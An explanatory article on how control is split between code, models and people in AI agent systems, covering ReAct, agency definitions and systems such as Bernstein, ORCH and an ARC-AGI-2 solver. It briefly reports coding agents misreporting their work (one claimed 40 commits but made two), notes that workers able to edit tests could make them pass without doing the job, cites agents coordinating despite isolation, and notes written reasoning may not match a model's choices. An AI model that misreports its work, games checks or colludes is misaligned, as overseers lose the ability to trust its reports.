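# Orchestrators and reasoners in AI agents: can the controlling shell stay passive?

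## What an orchestrator decides, and what would make it an agent

An orchestrator is the component of an AI system that decides which other components run, on what input and in what order. Systems that need one often make many calls per task to large language models, which are programs that take in text and produce a continuation of it. The orchestrator may be forty lines of ordinary code that do the same thing every time, or it may itself be a language model that reads the task, chooses a course of action and changes it along the way. For builders, the difference mostly affects cost and reliability. It also matters for AI safety, because code that only passes messages between models has no goal, whereas a component that chooses its steps to achieve a result may pursue that result in ways its designers never anticipated.

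### The parts of the system

*Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) describes the basic operation. A program sends the model a prompt, which usually contains an instruction about how to behave, some context such as the conversation so far, and the task. The model can only return text, so it needs a tool call to look something up or change a file. The prompt lists the available tools and the format for requesting one, and the model writes a request in that format. The surrounding software recognises the request, runs the tool and usually pastes the result into the next prompt. When a tool needs a database password, the software holds it rather than the model.

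That software is the shell (developers also call it a harness, scaffold or runtime). It builds the prompts, keeps the record of what has happened between calls, runs the tools and enforces limits. Different parties can own different parts of it. In one arrangement OpenAI offers, the developer's server holds the tools, stored state and approval decisions, while OpenAI's software kit runs the loop that calls the model. In another, OpenAI manages the agent and also saves its progress.

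A reasoner is a component, usually a single model call, that works on a problem it is given and returns a result. The orchestrator is whatever decides which reasoners run. In a simple system, it is part of the shell's code. In others, it is a model whose requests the shell carries out within limits. The word "agent" doesn't distinguish these parts well because people use it for nearly all of them. Weber uses it for any component that takes a prompt and gives a response, and notes that other writers reserve it for components with tools, an ability to plan, or some control over what happens next.

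### Six decisions, three possible deciders

Asking who makes each decision is more useful than asking which label fits. Any system of this kind has to make six decisions, and code, a model or a person can make each one.

| Decision | Code | A model | A person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | A nightly job always asks for a summary of the day's complaints | A model turns a vague request into a task in its own words | A user types a question |
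| The next step | Step two always follows step one | A model picks the next tool | An operator picks from a menu |
| The instructions each reasoner gets | A template with a blank for the question | A model writes a new prompt for each reasoner | A user edits the prompt before it goes out |
| Which result is accepted | A majority count, or a test the answer has to pass | A model reads the candidates and chooses | An editor approves one draft |
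| When to stop | After three answers, or ten minutes | A model declares the task complete | A user presses the stop button |
| What the system is permitted to do | A fixed list of tools | A second model screens each request | A manager approves each payment |

The last column covers people who choose while the system is running. It excludes the programmer, who chose for every case before any of them arose. An orchestrator is passive if all its control decisions follow from rules its programmers wrote in advance, even if it takes its goal from a user and runs very capable models.

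Deciders can also share a decision. A model may be free to stop at any time, while the code stops it after ten rounds if it hasn't already, so both decide when to stop. Most real systems have at least one shared decision like this.

### One question, three programs

Suppose a user wants to know which of two bridges opened first, and a program puts the question to three solvers and takes a vote.

```
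question = ask_user()
answers  = run in parallel, 3 times:
               call_model("Reason step by step, then answer: " + question)
return most_common(answers)
```

This is a small version of a technique from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which is to sample several lines of reasoning from one model and keep the most common final answer, regardless of how each line reached it. The user sets the goal and the code determines everything else, including some things its author may not have considered. If the solvers return three different answers, `most_common` still has to return something, perhaps whichever came in first, and that is a rule for accepting results even if nobody intended it.

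One changed answer from a model can flip the vote here, but the models do not affect which line of the program runs next. For that reason, Hugging Face's *What are agents?*, the introduction to a software library for building agents, puts programs of this sort at the bottom of its scale of agency.

The second program asks a model which way to go.

```
question = ask_user()
branch   = call_model("Reply LOOKUP or REASON for this question: " + question)
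if branch == "LOOKUP":
    page = search(question)
    return call_model("Answer from this page: " + page + question)
else:
    return vote_of_three(question)        # the first program
```

Only the choice of the next step has moved to the model, and the model can only pick between two branches that the author wrote. Any reply other than LOOKUP, even nonsense, leads to the vote. The prompts are still templates, the program still ends where the author chose, and it never shows the outcome to the model that picked the branch.

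In the third program the model runs the loop.

```
history = [ask_user()]
repeat at most 7 times:
    thought, action = call_model(history, tools = [search, solve, finish])
    if action is finish(answer):
        return answer
    result = run(action)
    history.add(thought, action, result)
return vote_of_three(history[0])
```

The tool `solve(prompt)` sends a prompt to a solver like the three in the first program. Without this tool, the rest is close to the ReAct loop, the pattern behind most current agents, which Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *ReAct* (2022). Their question-answering version had a `search` action that returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, a `lookup` action that returned the next sentence containing a given string, and a `finish` action.

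In ReAct's formal description, an agent at step *t* has a context *c<sub>t</sub>*, which is everything it has observed and done so far, and a policy π(*a<sub>t</sub>* | *c<sub>t</sub>*), which gives the probability of each action in that context. Ordinarily the actions come from a set *A* of things that do something in the environment. ReAct enlarges the set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. An action from *L* is called a "thought". It doesn't change the environment or return an observation. It is only added to the context, so that *c<sub>t+1</sub>* = (*c<sub>t</sub>*, thought), and later steps can build on it. This matters for control because, as *SemaClaw* (2026) points out in restating ReAct, when a tool returns something unexpected, the agent can take it into account in its next thought and redirect the work without outside intervention.

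Compared with the first program, four of the six decisions have moved to the model. The model picks each next step from an open-ended range, because it chooses the search terms as well as the tool. It writes the instructions for any solver it starts. It decides which result to accept, because it can put any answer in `finish`, including one that every solver rejected. It also decides when to stop, up to the seventh round. The user still sets the goal, and the list of tools is still set in code.

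The cap of seven comes from the original experiments. Yao and colleagues allowed seven steps on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two or more Wikipedia passages, and five on Fever, a set of claims to verify. They found that further steps did not help, and only 0.84% of the correct runs on HotpotQA and 1.33% of those on Fever had used every step. The cap was still needed because the model often got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions, even though it could have ended the run itself. This failure was specific to ReAct. They counted it among the reasoning errors, which made up 47% of the failed HotpotQA runs that they examined by hand.

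When the steps ran out, the code fell back on a majority vote over 21 samples. With Google's PaLM-540B, the loop alone got 27.4% of HotpotQA answers exactly right, the vote alone 33.4%, and the loop with the vote as fallback 35.1%. These scores are from 2022 and are a poor guide to present models, but the division of labour has lasted. Yao and colleagues also tried the reverse order, starting with the vote and turning to the loop if the leading answer won fewer than half the samples. This did best on Fever, at 64.6%. Going by the six decisions, code chooses the next step in both combinations, using evidence the model supplied, because the triggers are a step limit and a vote threshold that were fixed beforehand. Yao and colleagues' description of the model deciding when to switch therefore isn't quite right.

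### Workflows, agents and the pattern in between

The best-known attempt to classify such systems is Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, December 2024). It calls a system a workflow if models and tools are "orchestrated through predefined code paths", and an agent if the model directs its own process and tool use. By this definition, the first two programs above are workflows, which the post calls voting and routing, and the third is an agent. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, where predictability matters, and agents for open-ended problems where the number of steps is unpredictable. It warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound, and mentions a maximum number of iterations as a common way to keep control.

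Anthropic lists the orchestrator-workers pattern as a workflow, but it fits that category awkwardly. In this pattern, a central model, the orchestrator, breaks a task into subtasks, hands them to worker models and combines their results. Anthropic says that the subtasks are not defined in advance and that the orchestrator determines them from the input.

Weber classifies the same pattern the opposite way. In her account, some authors reserve the term "autonomous" for architectures in which a model determines how many model calls a task takes. Orchestrator-workers meets this criterion, as does the ReAct loop. Weber cites Anthropic's own post for this usage, but the post contains no such criterion. The criterion is still worth considering on its merits.

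The two classifications are based on different rows of the table. In a plain orchestrator-workers system, the code fixes the order of steps, from the split through the workers and the synthesis to the end. Anthropic's label is defensible because this path is predefined. Within the path, though, the model decides how many workers there are, what each one is told and what to keep of their results, and a count of calls reflects the first of these decisions. Neither test is a good proxy for the whole table. Taken literally, counting calls makes the second program above autonomous, since the model's one-word reply determines whether the task takes two calls or four. Weber treats routers as having a fixed number of calls, which is clearly sensible but requires some judgement beyond the criterion.

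Hugging Face's documentation treats agency as a continuous spectrum instead of drawing a line. It defines agents as programs in which a model's outputs control the workflow. The spectrum runs from output that has no effect on the program, through an if/else switch and a choice of function, to loops that the model continues or ends, and finally to models that start other agents or write their own tools. This seems closer to the truth, though a single scale still combines several things. A router near the bottom may have a branch that issues refunds, while a loop much further up may only be able to read Wikipedia. What could go wrong in each depends at least as much on its permissions as on who controls the flow.

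The scale also doesn't measure whether a person is present. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its design lets it act without user involvement, and names five roles for the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. Developers can choose the level of autonomy separately from the agent's capabilities. Autonomy in this sense is also separate from how much the model controls. Weber describes business workflows that start on a schedule and run unattended, but the model doesn't choose the order of steps because its calls come at fixed points in a fixed sequence.

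### Control outside and inside the model

The table's three columns can be reduced to two by asking whether a control decision happens inside the trained model or outside it. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (April 2026) compares language-model agents with brains, where prediction and control developed together. In an agent, they are separate. A learned core produces text, an engineered runtime turns some of that text into actions, and the two communicate through a narrow channel of prompts and structured requests. The paper names the boundary after Descartes's division of mind from body, as a label for the architecture and not as a claim about minds.

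Control is *exogenous* when people or software outside the learned model handle functions such as goal setting, permissions, stopping rules, error recovery and checks on results, and *endogenous* when the model handles them itself. In the first program, all control is exogenous. In the third, much of it is endogenous, but the tool list, step limit and fallback remain exogenous.

*The Cartesian Cut* uses ReAct as an example and places more of the loop outside the model than the third program suggests. It lists when to halt and what counts as success among the things that the runtime determines in agents of this type. This is true of the cap and the line that checks for `finish`. But the model determines when the evidence is sufficient, and the runtime then just returns the answer, so a stopping rule in code may only detect that the model has stopped.

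Much practical safety work depends on exogenous control. Developers can log what crosses the boundary, restrict the tools, run code in a sealed environment and limit the rate of actions, all without retraining the model. The most restrictive form of this approach is the bounded service, a system that advises or verifies while people keep the authority to act. The drawback is what the paper calls wrapper sensitivity, meaning that the same model can behave reliably or erratically depending on seemingly trivial details of how the shell words its prompts and stores its memory. Logging also has a limit. Even a complete log of the "thought" lines in a ReAct record is not a complete account of the control decisions, because a model's written reasoning need not match the computation that produced its choice. The paper predicts that the boundary will weaken over time as training moves control into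 the model.

Control code can run outside a model even though a model wrote it. At the top of Hugging Face's scale, a model writes code and defines its own tools. Once that code is running, it sits outside the model and would look like exogenous control on a diagram. But no developer specified it in advance, and a model may have written it ten seconds earlier. Whether the shell is passive depends on who wrote its rules and when, as well as where they run.

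### Adapting at run time and being redesigned

So far we have only identified where decisions happen, not when a component that makes them is an agent in the stronger sense of acting to bring about a result. A majority vote "decides" which answer wins, but nobody would say it wants the answer to be correct.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, offer a causal test for agency. An agent, roughly, is a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. They contrast a firm that sets prices to maximise profit with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them, but the rock would not grow if the pipe were wider.

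Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares on an icy floor. It chooses left or right (*D*). Its position *X* matches the choice with probability *p* = 0.75, and otherwise it slides the opposite way. Cheese lies to the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and to the left otherwise, and the mouse gets utility *U* = 1 if it reaches the cheese. Choosing right succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. If *q* changes to 0.1, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that is aware of the change goes left. Changing *p* to 0.25 instead, so that the ice reverses most moves, has the same effect.

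To represent this in a graph, Kenton and colleagues give every ordinary variable a second one, its mechanism, which specifies how that variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of *D* is the mouse's decision rule; the mechanisms of *X* and *U* contain *p* and *q*. The mouse can be identified as an agent because its decision rule depends on the mechanisms of variables downstream of its decision. Two more experiments distinguish the mouse's goal from its means. Cutting the link between position and cheese removes the mouse's reason to respond to changes in the ice, which shows that position was only a means. When the link between the choice and everything after it is cut, the mouse stops responding to the cheese as well, so it had been responding because of what its choice could achieve.

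A thermostat is a borderline case under this definition. If the heater were rewired to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, making the room colder. The thermostat by itself is therefore not an agent, because it responds to the temperature but not to a change in what its own action does. The thermostat *together with the process that created it* does count, because its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning (learning from reward), because the training process adapts but the finished policy, once frozen, generally does not.

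The vote of three is like a thermostat in this respect. If users begin asking about a subject on which all the solvers share the same misconception, the majority answer will be reliably wrong, and the program will keep returning it. A developer who reads the logs may replace the vote with a search. The developer and the program together will then have adapted, but the developer will have made the change, between runs, when somebody could discuss, test or refuse it.

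In the third program, by contrast, if `search` starts returning junk, the junk lands in the history, and a competent model will probably try `solve` instead or reword the query within the same run, without a developer's involvement. Whether this passes the test depends on how one reads it. Strictly, the model's policy is the map from contexts to actions, and because the weights are frozen, that map stayed the same when the search tool broke. On that reading the model is like the frozen reinforcement learner, and the agent is the training process. But one could equally take a whole run as the unit, and then the course of action did change because its effects had changed. Kenton and colleagues remark that humans pass easily, partly because one can tell them in ordinary language that the consequences of their actions have changed. One can tell a language model that too. The second reading seems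 more useful for orchestrators, because it tracks whether the program can correct towards the outcome before anyone has had a chance to look.

The definition leaves this choice open. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that *Discovering Agents* never specifies what makes a variable a mechanism. The same causal model can be drawn with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent only when they are included. An orchestrator's running history is an obvious example. The loop counts as adapting if the history is drawn as part of its decision rule, but not if it is drawn as an ordinary input. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* also calls the algorithm theoretical and not something to apply in practice. The guarantee that the algorithm recovers the right graph requires, among other assumptions, that every agent plays optimally in every situation, which no language model does.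 The definition still provides a good question to ask about a system, but it can't yet be used to measure one.

For an orchestrator, the question is roughly whether it changes course during a run, toward the result, when one of its actions starts to behave in a way its author did not foresee. It must find out about the change through its normal channels. The change must be unforeseen because ordinary code can contain a line like "if the search fails, take a vote". That line handles one broken tool very well, but the author made that adaptation in advance. An orchestrator is autonomous to the degree that it chooses its control decisions at run time to achieve an outcome, and it can be autonomous in some of the six decisions and not in others.

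The condition about channels matters just as much. The model that picks a branch in the second program would probably send fewer questions to a broken search engine if its prompt included the fact that the engine was broken. Without that information, it keeps replying LOOKUP, as the thermostat keeps switching on the heater. If the prompt had one more line reporting how the last twenty searches went, the same model, with the same weights and two branches, could start choosing branches based on those results.

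## Orchestrators written as ordinary code

Ordinary code can also record how its choices turned out and act on that record, so an orchestrator with no language model inside may adapt much more than the vote of three does. Bernstein, a scheduler for coding agents, uses fairly little run-time evidence. ORCH, which answers multiple-choice questions, can use more, and a controller that scores its possible next moves uses more still. The last example, Johan Land's solver for visual puzzles, is an exception to this order. Its code hardly adapts at all, but it had the highest verified score on its benchmark in February 2026.

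### Bernstein: a scheduler with no model in its core

Bernstein is an open-source program by Alex Chernysh that runs several coding agents on one software project. The agents are existing products such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Each runs a model in a loop much like ReAct's, with tools for editing files and running commands. Bernstein decides which agent gets which task, and when.

It does this in a repeating cycle called a tick. On each tick, the code fetches the open tasks, groups them by role (backend, frontend, testing) and takes the highest-priority batch for each role that needs workers. It starts a new worker on one to three tasks, in a separate working copy of the project. It also checks which workers have stopped sending a regular "still alive" signal, removes any that crashed and retries stalled tasks.

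Bernstein's *Lifecycle State Machines* lists twelve task states and thirty permitted moves between them. A task normally goes from open to claimed, in progress, done and closed. "Done" means only that the worker reported completion. The task closes after a component called the janitor has checked the work, for example that a required file exists and the tests pass, and the worker's changes have been merged into the project. If the check fails, the task becomes failed and can return to open, by default up to three times. If a worker crashes midway, its task becomes orphaned, and the code merges the partial work, gives up or puts the task back in the queue. Any other move raises an error.

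The table controls which moves can follow which, but it doesn't check whether a move is justified, because every move has the same guard, which always allows it. Workers also determine when many of the moves happen, by claiming a task, reporting success or failure, declaring that something else is blocking them, or splitting their task into subtasks. The code determines what each report leads to.

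Chernysh gives the reasons for this design in Bernstein's *Why Deterministic Orchestration*. In an earlier system, built for a competition, a language model called PAPA read status reports from twelve workers and assigned their tasks. The system completed more than 737 tasks in about 47 hours, but only about three of the twelve workers did real work. PAPA repeatedly "fell asleep", in Chernysh's phrase, and the workers then ran out of tasks until a person stepped in. Its prompt contained 350 lines of instructions against sleeping, but they didn't reliably prevent it. One worker made no code commits and posted 283 messages, 138 of them complaints that it had nothing to do. Another claimed 40 commits but had made two.

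Chernysh concludes from this that the manager must be code. A model manager is an unpredictable single point of failure, it spends tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) on coordination, and its context grows with the number of workers. Its mistakes are also hard to reproduce, whereas a programmer can write a test for a wrong scheduling rule in code and fix it.

The evidence is thin, and Chernysh labels it an anecdote with no published raw data. Besides replacing the manager, the redesign made the workers short-lived and added the janitor, and either change might have fixed the idle workers and false claims even under a model manager. The estimates of token use are also inconsistent. Bernstein's *ADR-006* (2026), the record of the decision, dated 22 March, puts coordination for a system on that scale at tens of thousands of tokens, while the later explanation puts it at tens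 of millions. In Bernstein's *Deterministic vs. LLM-Based Orchestration*, Chernysh estimates that a model manager reads 5,000 to 20,000 tokens per tick. At that rate, tens of thousands would cover only a handful of ticks, so the larger figure is more plausible. OpenProgram and ATLAS, discussed in the next section, provide some measured comparisons of code and model control.

The ban on models covers only the scheduler. Its code doesn't import any software for calling a model, but three separate, optional modules do. One turns a broad goal into a list of tasks if the user hasn't supplied a plan. Another reviews finished code after the janitor's checks and can send it back for correction. A third uses a different model to verify high-stakes changes. So when Bernstein starts from a broad goal, a model generates the tasks and the text that workers later receive, and the scheduler only sets the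 order of the tasks.

Chernysh acknowledges that the scheduler can't resolve ambiguity, such as which kind of test "add tests" means, and can't replan if a worker discovers that the plan was wrong. Chernysh would still use a model manager for jobs with fewer than about 20 tasks and four workers, where the work is loosely defined and assigning it takes some creativity.

Bernstein adjusts to what happens. Its router can try a cheap model first and move to a better one after a failure, and a monitor can kill a worker that uses too many tokens. Time limits start at 15 minutes for a small task and two hours for a very large one, and the code adjusts them based on how long past tasks took. Workers gain permissions as their track record improves.

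None of this meets the test from *Discovering Agents*, which is whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Suppose longer time limits began to damage the work because workers with spare time made unnecessary changes. Tasks would take longer, and a rule based on past durations would presumably allow later tasks even more time. Like the thermostat, the code responds to the measurement and not to the effects of its own response.

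Kenton and colleagues argue that much of the goal-directedness of simple systems comes from the process that created them. In Bernstein, for example, Chernysh watched a model manager fail and replaced it with a scheduler, and the change left a dated record that others can dispute. But Bernstein's documentation also lists "end-to-end autonomous self-evolution", with a warning that an operator should supervise it in production. If that feature can rewrite scheduling rules, the rules may no longer come from a person who wrote them in advance.

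### ORCH: routing by past performance

*ORCH* (Zhou and Chan, February 2026) describes a system that sends one question to three inexpensive models (OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, DeepSeek-chat and xAI's Grok-2) and merges their analyses.

The code puts a multiple-choice question and its options into a standard format. A model acting as dispatcher then proposes three sub-questions, which might cover the concept involved, the options that can be ruled out and the consistency of the remaining ones. If that breakdown is unreliable, the code uses three generic sub-questions instead. Each analyst model receives the full question and one sub-question, writes about 500 words and gives a provisional answer. A merging model then reads all three analyses and picks one option, and the code extracts the first valid letter from its reply.

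Zhou and Chan call ORCH deterministic, by which they mean that its routing and merging steps follow fixed rules. They set the models' sampling temperature to zero, which removes most of the deliberate randomness from the output, but note that providers may still change the models behind the service. The order of steps is fixed, but models make some of the decisions. One writes part of each analyst's instructions, and another decides which answer to accept. The merging model may choose an option that no analyst chose.

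In the basic version, the roles are fixed. An optional router can reassign the dispatching and merging jobs using each model's record. It scores each model on correctness, response time, cost and stability. Correctness raises the score, while delay, cost and recent errors lower it. The router picks the model with the highest score and breaks ties in a fixed order. By default, all three models still analyse every question.

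Each quantity is an exponential moving average, which gives recent results more weight:

*E<sub>t</sub>* = α · *s<sub>t</sub>* + (1 − α) · *E<sub>t−1</sub>*

Here *s<sub>t</sub>* is the latest observation, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is between 0 and 1. Suppose α = 0.2, model A has an average of 0.80, and model B has an average of 0.70. If A gets the next question wrong and B gets it right, A's average falls to 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.64, and B's rises to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.76. If the two are equal in everything else, B now takes over A's job. After ten more questions, these averages will account for only about 11% of the new ones, since 0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.107.

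The router needs information about which answers were correct to make this update. A benchmark supplies that information, but a live service usually doesn't, so Zhou and Chan treat the router as a tool for evaluation and suggest that a deployed version would need a substitute, such as delayed feedback from users.

They tested ORCH on samples from MMLU (four-option questions from many academic subjects), MMLU-Pro (harder, with ten options) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

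| Benchmark | Best single model | Vote of three | ORCH, fixed roles | ORCH with router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 76.7% | 74.0% | 81.3% | 82.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 55.7% | 50.7% | 73.3% | 75.3% |
| GSM8K | 44.0% | 39.7% | 94.0% | not reported |

ORCH cost roughly three times as much as the vote and took 11 to 18 seconds per question, while the vote took three. Its lead over the best single model was not statistically significant on MMLU (*p* ≈ 0.088), but it was on the other two benchmarks. The paper gives the MMLU-Pro sample as 60 questions from three categories in one place and 300 questions in another, and the significance test uses 300.

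Orchestration may explain little of these gains. The single models replied in about a second on average, and in the vote each returned only an option, while ORCH's analysts wrote several paragraphs before answering. The single models scored 28% to 44% on school mathematics, which suggests they had no room to work the problems out. Zhou and Chan didn't test a single model that could write at similar length, so their results can't show how much of the gain came from coordination rather than from writing out the reasoning.

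The router itself contributes little. On MMLU, 15 questions were answered correctly only with the router and 13 only without it, a difference that chance easily explains (*p* ≈ 0.71). The difference on MMLU-Pro wasn't significant either.

With fixed roles, ORCH fails the causal test. With the router, it does adapt slightly toward correct answers, but only by changing which of three models does which of two jobs. If a provider quietly replaced one model with a worse one, the router would demote it during the run, whatever the cause and whether or not Zhou and Chan had anticipated it. Zhou and Chan describe the correctness score as a record of each model's answers. If that means its own answers and not the merged ones, a model that answered well but merged badly could keep the merging job indefinitely, and the router would again resemble the thermostat. Without answer keys or a substitute for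 them, the correctness score would stop changing altogether.

### A maximiser with five moves

Both systems above choose from what has already happened. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Guided Orchestration for Cost-Efficient Tool-Augmented LLM Services*, built a controller that looks ahead, if only by one step. At each step it chooses among five actions: respond, retrieve a document, call a tool, verify, or stop. It gives each action *a* in the current state *s<sub>t</sub>* a utility and takes the highest:

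*U*(*a* | *s<sub>t</sub>*) = Gain − λ<sub>1</sub> · StepCost − λ<sub>2</sub> · Uncertainty − λ<sub>3</sub> · Redundancy

All four terms depend on the action and the state. The state holds the question, the steps taken so far, the evidence found and the budget used. Gain is the expected benefit of the action, and the redundancy term penalises repeating an earlier search. An operator can adjust the weights λ to make the system use less of its budget or be more thorough.

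In an example with illustrative numbers, the weights on cost, uncertainty and redundancy are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. Retrieving has a gain of 0.6, a cost of 0.4, an uncertainty of 0.2 and no redundancy, so its utility is 0.6 − 0.20 − 0.06 = 0.34. Responding now has a gain of 0.4, a cost of 0.2, an uncertainty of 0.5 and no redundancy, so its utility is 0.4 − 0.10 − 0.15 = 0.15, and the controller retrieves. If the next search would nearly repeat the first, with a redundancy of 0.8 and all else equal, its utility drops by 0.32 to 0.02, and the controller responds instead.

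Ordinary code does the arithmetic, but the language model supplies the most important inputs. At every step, the controller sends the model a summary of the state, and the model estimates the gain and the uncertainty. The code keeps both estimates between 0 and 1.

Liu and colleagues tested the controller on 200 HotpotQA questions. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer.

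| Method | F1 | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One search, then an answer | 0.163 | 451 |
| ReAct loop | 0.266 | 547 |
| Utility controller | 0.236 | 1,294 |
| Utility controller, redundancy judged by meaning | 0.237 | 1,157 |

The ReAct loop, in which the model simply chooses its next action, scored higher with less than half the tokens. The 10.6% saving that Liu and colleagues emphasise is the difference between the last two rows. They present the controller as a way to inspect and tune the trade-off between quality and cost, not as the most accurate method. That is a reasonable aim, but even the version in those two rows that used fewer tokens needed about twice as many as ReAct.

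The model's estimates weren't very informative either. The correlation with final F1 was 0.148 for estimated gain and 0.013 for estimated uncertainty. Removing any one of the gain, uncertainty, redundancy or stopping components raised F1 slightly and token use a lot, so the formula seems to have helped mainly by limiting token use.

Whether a maximiser with five moves is an agent depends on whether the numbers it compares change when the actions start to have different effects. Taking the largest of five numbers isn't enough, since a program that sorts a list does something similar. If the search engine began returning useless results, the model would probably lower its estimate of the gain from another search, and the controller would stop searching. But that adaptation would come from the model. If a fixed table of gains replaced the model, the same code would keep searching until the redundancy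 penalty or the step limit stopped it.

If the test is applied to a whole run, the code and the model together therefore pass it to about the same extent as a ReAct loop, but the code alone doesn't pass. Defining a passive orchestrator as one that follows rules written in advance is also too weak, because "take the action that the model rates highest" is such a rule and it leaves most of the decision to the model. Splitting the choice this way does help an operator, because the log records a score for each term and the weights can restrain the model. But the operator still can't tell from the log why the model gave those estimates.

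A short list of moves is also not much of a limit by itself, because "call a tool" counts as one move even if the tool can run any program. In these experiments, the only tool was a search over a fixed collection of documents, which can do little harm.

### Land's solver: fixed code around strong models

ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark of puzzles made from small coloured grids. The solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of input and output grids and apply it to a new input, with two guesses allowed. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a solver that runs many attempts in parallel and then compares them.

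The code starts with eight attempts, in which models treat the puzzle either as text or as a programming problem. If the answers agree strongly, the code skips the remaining attempts. Otherwise it continues to a total of 29, of which eight use text, ten use an image of the grids and eleven write a program. The models are GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, and none of them has access to another's attempt. Three separate GPT-5.2 calls then judge the attempts. Each reads all of them, including the reasoning, and names a first and a second choice. A judge may also build a new answer from parts of several failed ones.

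The code gives two points to each first choice and one to each second choice, then submits the two grids with the most points. For example, if three judges chose A then B, A then C, and B then A, the code would give A five points, B three and C one, and submit A and B.

In February 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, verified that Land's system scored 72.9% on puzzles Land had not seen, at $38.99 per puzzle. The best single model on the leaderboard at the time, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2% at $15.72 per puzzle. Later single models have passed Land's score, which fits Land's prediction that stronger models would shrink the advantage of any fixed arrangement.

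Land's code determines which models run, what prompts they get, when to stop early and how to count the choices the judges make. In a test Land ran on the public puzzles, the judges' selections were compared with a plain majority count over the same attempts. The judges got seven more of the 167 test grids right, and building new answers added one. In one case, twelve attempts agreed on one wrong grid and eight on another, and the judges picked the only correct attempt. In 17 other cases, though, they passed over a correct attempt. These figures come from one run, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that moving one decision from code to a model raised the score by about four percentage points.

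Land also tried giving the models more direction. Step-by-step templates, hints from an earlier call and a prescribed search for objects all made results worse on the hardest puzzles, apparently because the attempts became too similar. This wasn't a controlled comparison with equal budgets, but it is some evidence for a shell that doesn't direct how its reasoners work.

The code adapts very little. Its early-stopping rule worked on 36 of the 37 grids where it applied. On the other grid, all the models applied a colour key as in the examples, although its meaning was reversed. If such shared mistakes became common, the code would still stop early, because it checks whether the models agree but not whether agreement still indicates a correct answer.

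Network failures provide a more expensive example. In the public test, only 2,216 of 14,106 calls to GPT-5.2 succeeded, but the code kept retrying. Land suspects that similar failures roughly doubled the cost of the official run. An orchestrator trying to get correct answers cheaply might have shifted work to the other two models, but Land had written no rule for that, and nothing carries over from one puzzle to the next. The judges can handle an unusual set of attempts, but they can't request another or change what runs. By the causal test, the control code is not an agent, even though it calls some of the most capable models available when Land built it.

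### What the scheduler leaves open

The six decisions fall out quite differently in the four systems, even though each has a controller written in code.

| Decision | Bernstein | ORCH | Utility controller | Land's solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | A person; a model may divide it into tasks | A person | A person | A person |
| The next step | Code, from a queue that workers can add to | Code | Code, using the model's estimates | Code |
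| The instructions each reasoner gets | A template plus task text from a person or a model | A template plus a model's sub-question | The model, within a fixed loop | Fixed templates |
| Which result is accepted | Code checks, with optional model review | A model | The model | Three calls to one model, with code counting points |
| When to stop | Code for the run; workers report each task done | Code | Code, using the model's estimates, with a step limit | Code |
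| What the system is permitted to do | Code, with permissions that grow over time | Code; analysts only return text | Code; one search tool | Code; some attempts can run programs in a sandbox |

A passive scheduler limits its own choices but not those of its workers, so the system as a whole may be far from passive. ORCH is nearly passive throughout, because its analysts have no tools and can only return text. Bernstein's scheduler is just as predictable, but each of its workers can plan, edit files and run commands until its time limit runs out. Between assigning a task and checking the result, the scheduler receives little more than a signal that the worker is still running.

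The janitor narrows this gap by testing the work instead of trusting the worker's report. But it checks only for the signals someone specified, and a worker that can edit the tests may make them pass without doing the job. Isolation is another separate choice. By default, Bernstein gives each worker its own working copy, which prevents workers from overwriting one another's files but is still a folder on the same machine. It also supports containers and small virtual machines, which restrict a worker's access much more. An operator could apply the same restrictions to workers under a model manager.

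Even isolating agents may not stop them from influencing each other. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had coordinated with one another. In Bernstein, workers can influence each other without breaking any rule, because they share a bulletin board and can add tasks to the queue. When a worker adds a task, the scheduler follows its rules and starts another worker on something no person asked for.

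## OpenProgram and ATLAS: keeping the order of steps in the program

Bernstein's scheduler is ordinary code, but inside each of its workers a model still decides what to do next. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, argue that code should run that inner loop too. They say that loops, branches and stops need exact execution, which a language model can't provide because it samples every output from a probability distribution. In their alternative, Agentic Programming, an ordinary program controls the order of steps and calls a model only where a task needs reasoning or writing. The open-source software OpenProgram implements this approach. ATLAS, a separate system that translates old business software, provides a more careful test of the idea because its developers ran the same models under both kinds of control.

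### The case against sampled control

Qi and colleagues distinguish work that has one correct execution, such as repeating a step eight times, from work that has many acceptable outputs, such as summarising a page. A program carries out the first kind correctly however long the task is, while a model is useful for the second. Asking a model what should happen next treats the first kind of work as if it were the second. They call this a category error that neither better prompts nor stronger models can remove.

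Their example is a task that fetches eight web pages, summarises each one and writes a report. A model in charge of the task might fetch the first page twice, miss the fifth or start the report too early. A short program avoids all three mistakes:

```
summaries = []
for url in urls:                               # eight addresses
    summaries.add(call_model("Summarise: " + fetch(url)))
return call_model("Write a report from: " + summaries)
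```

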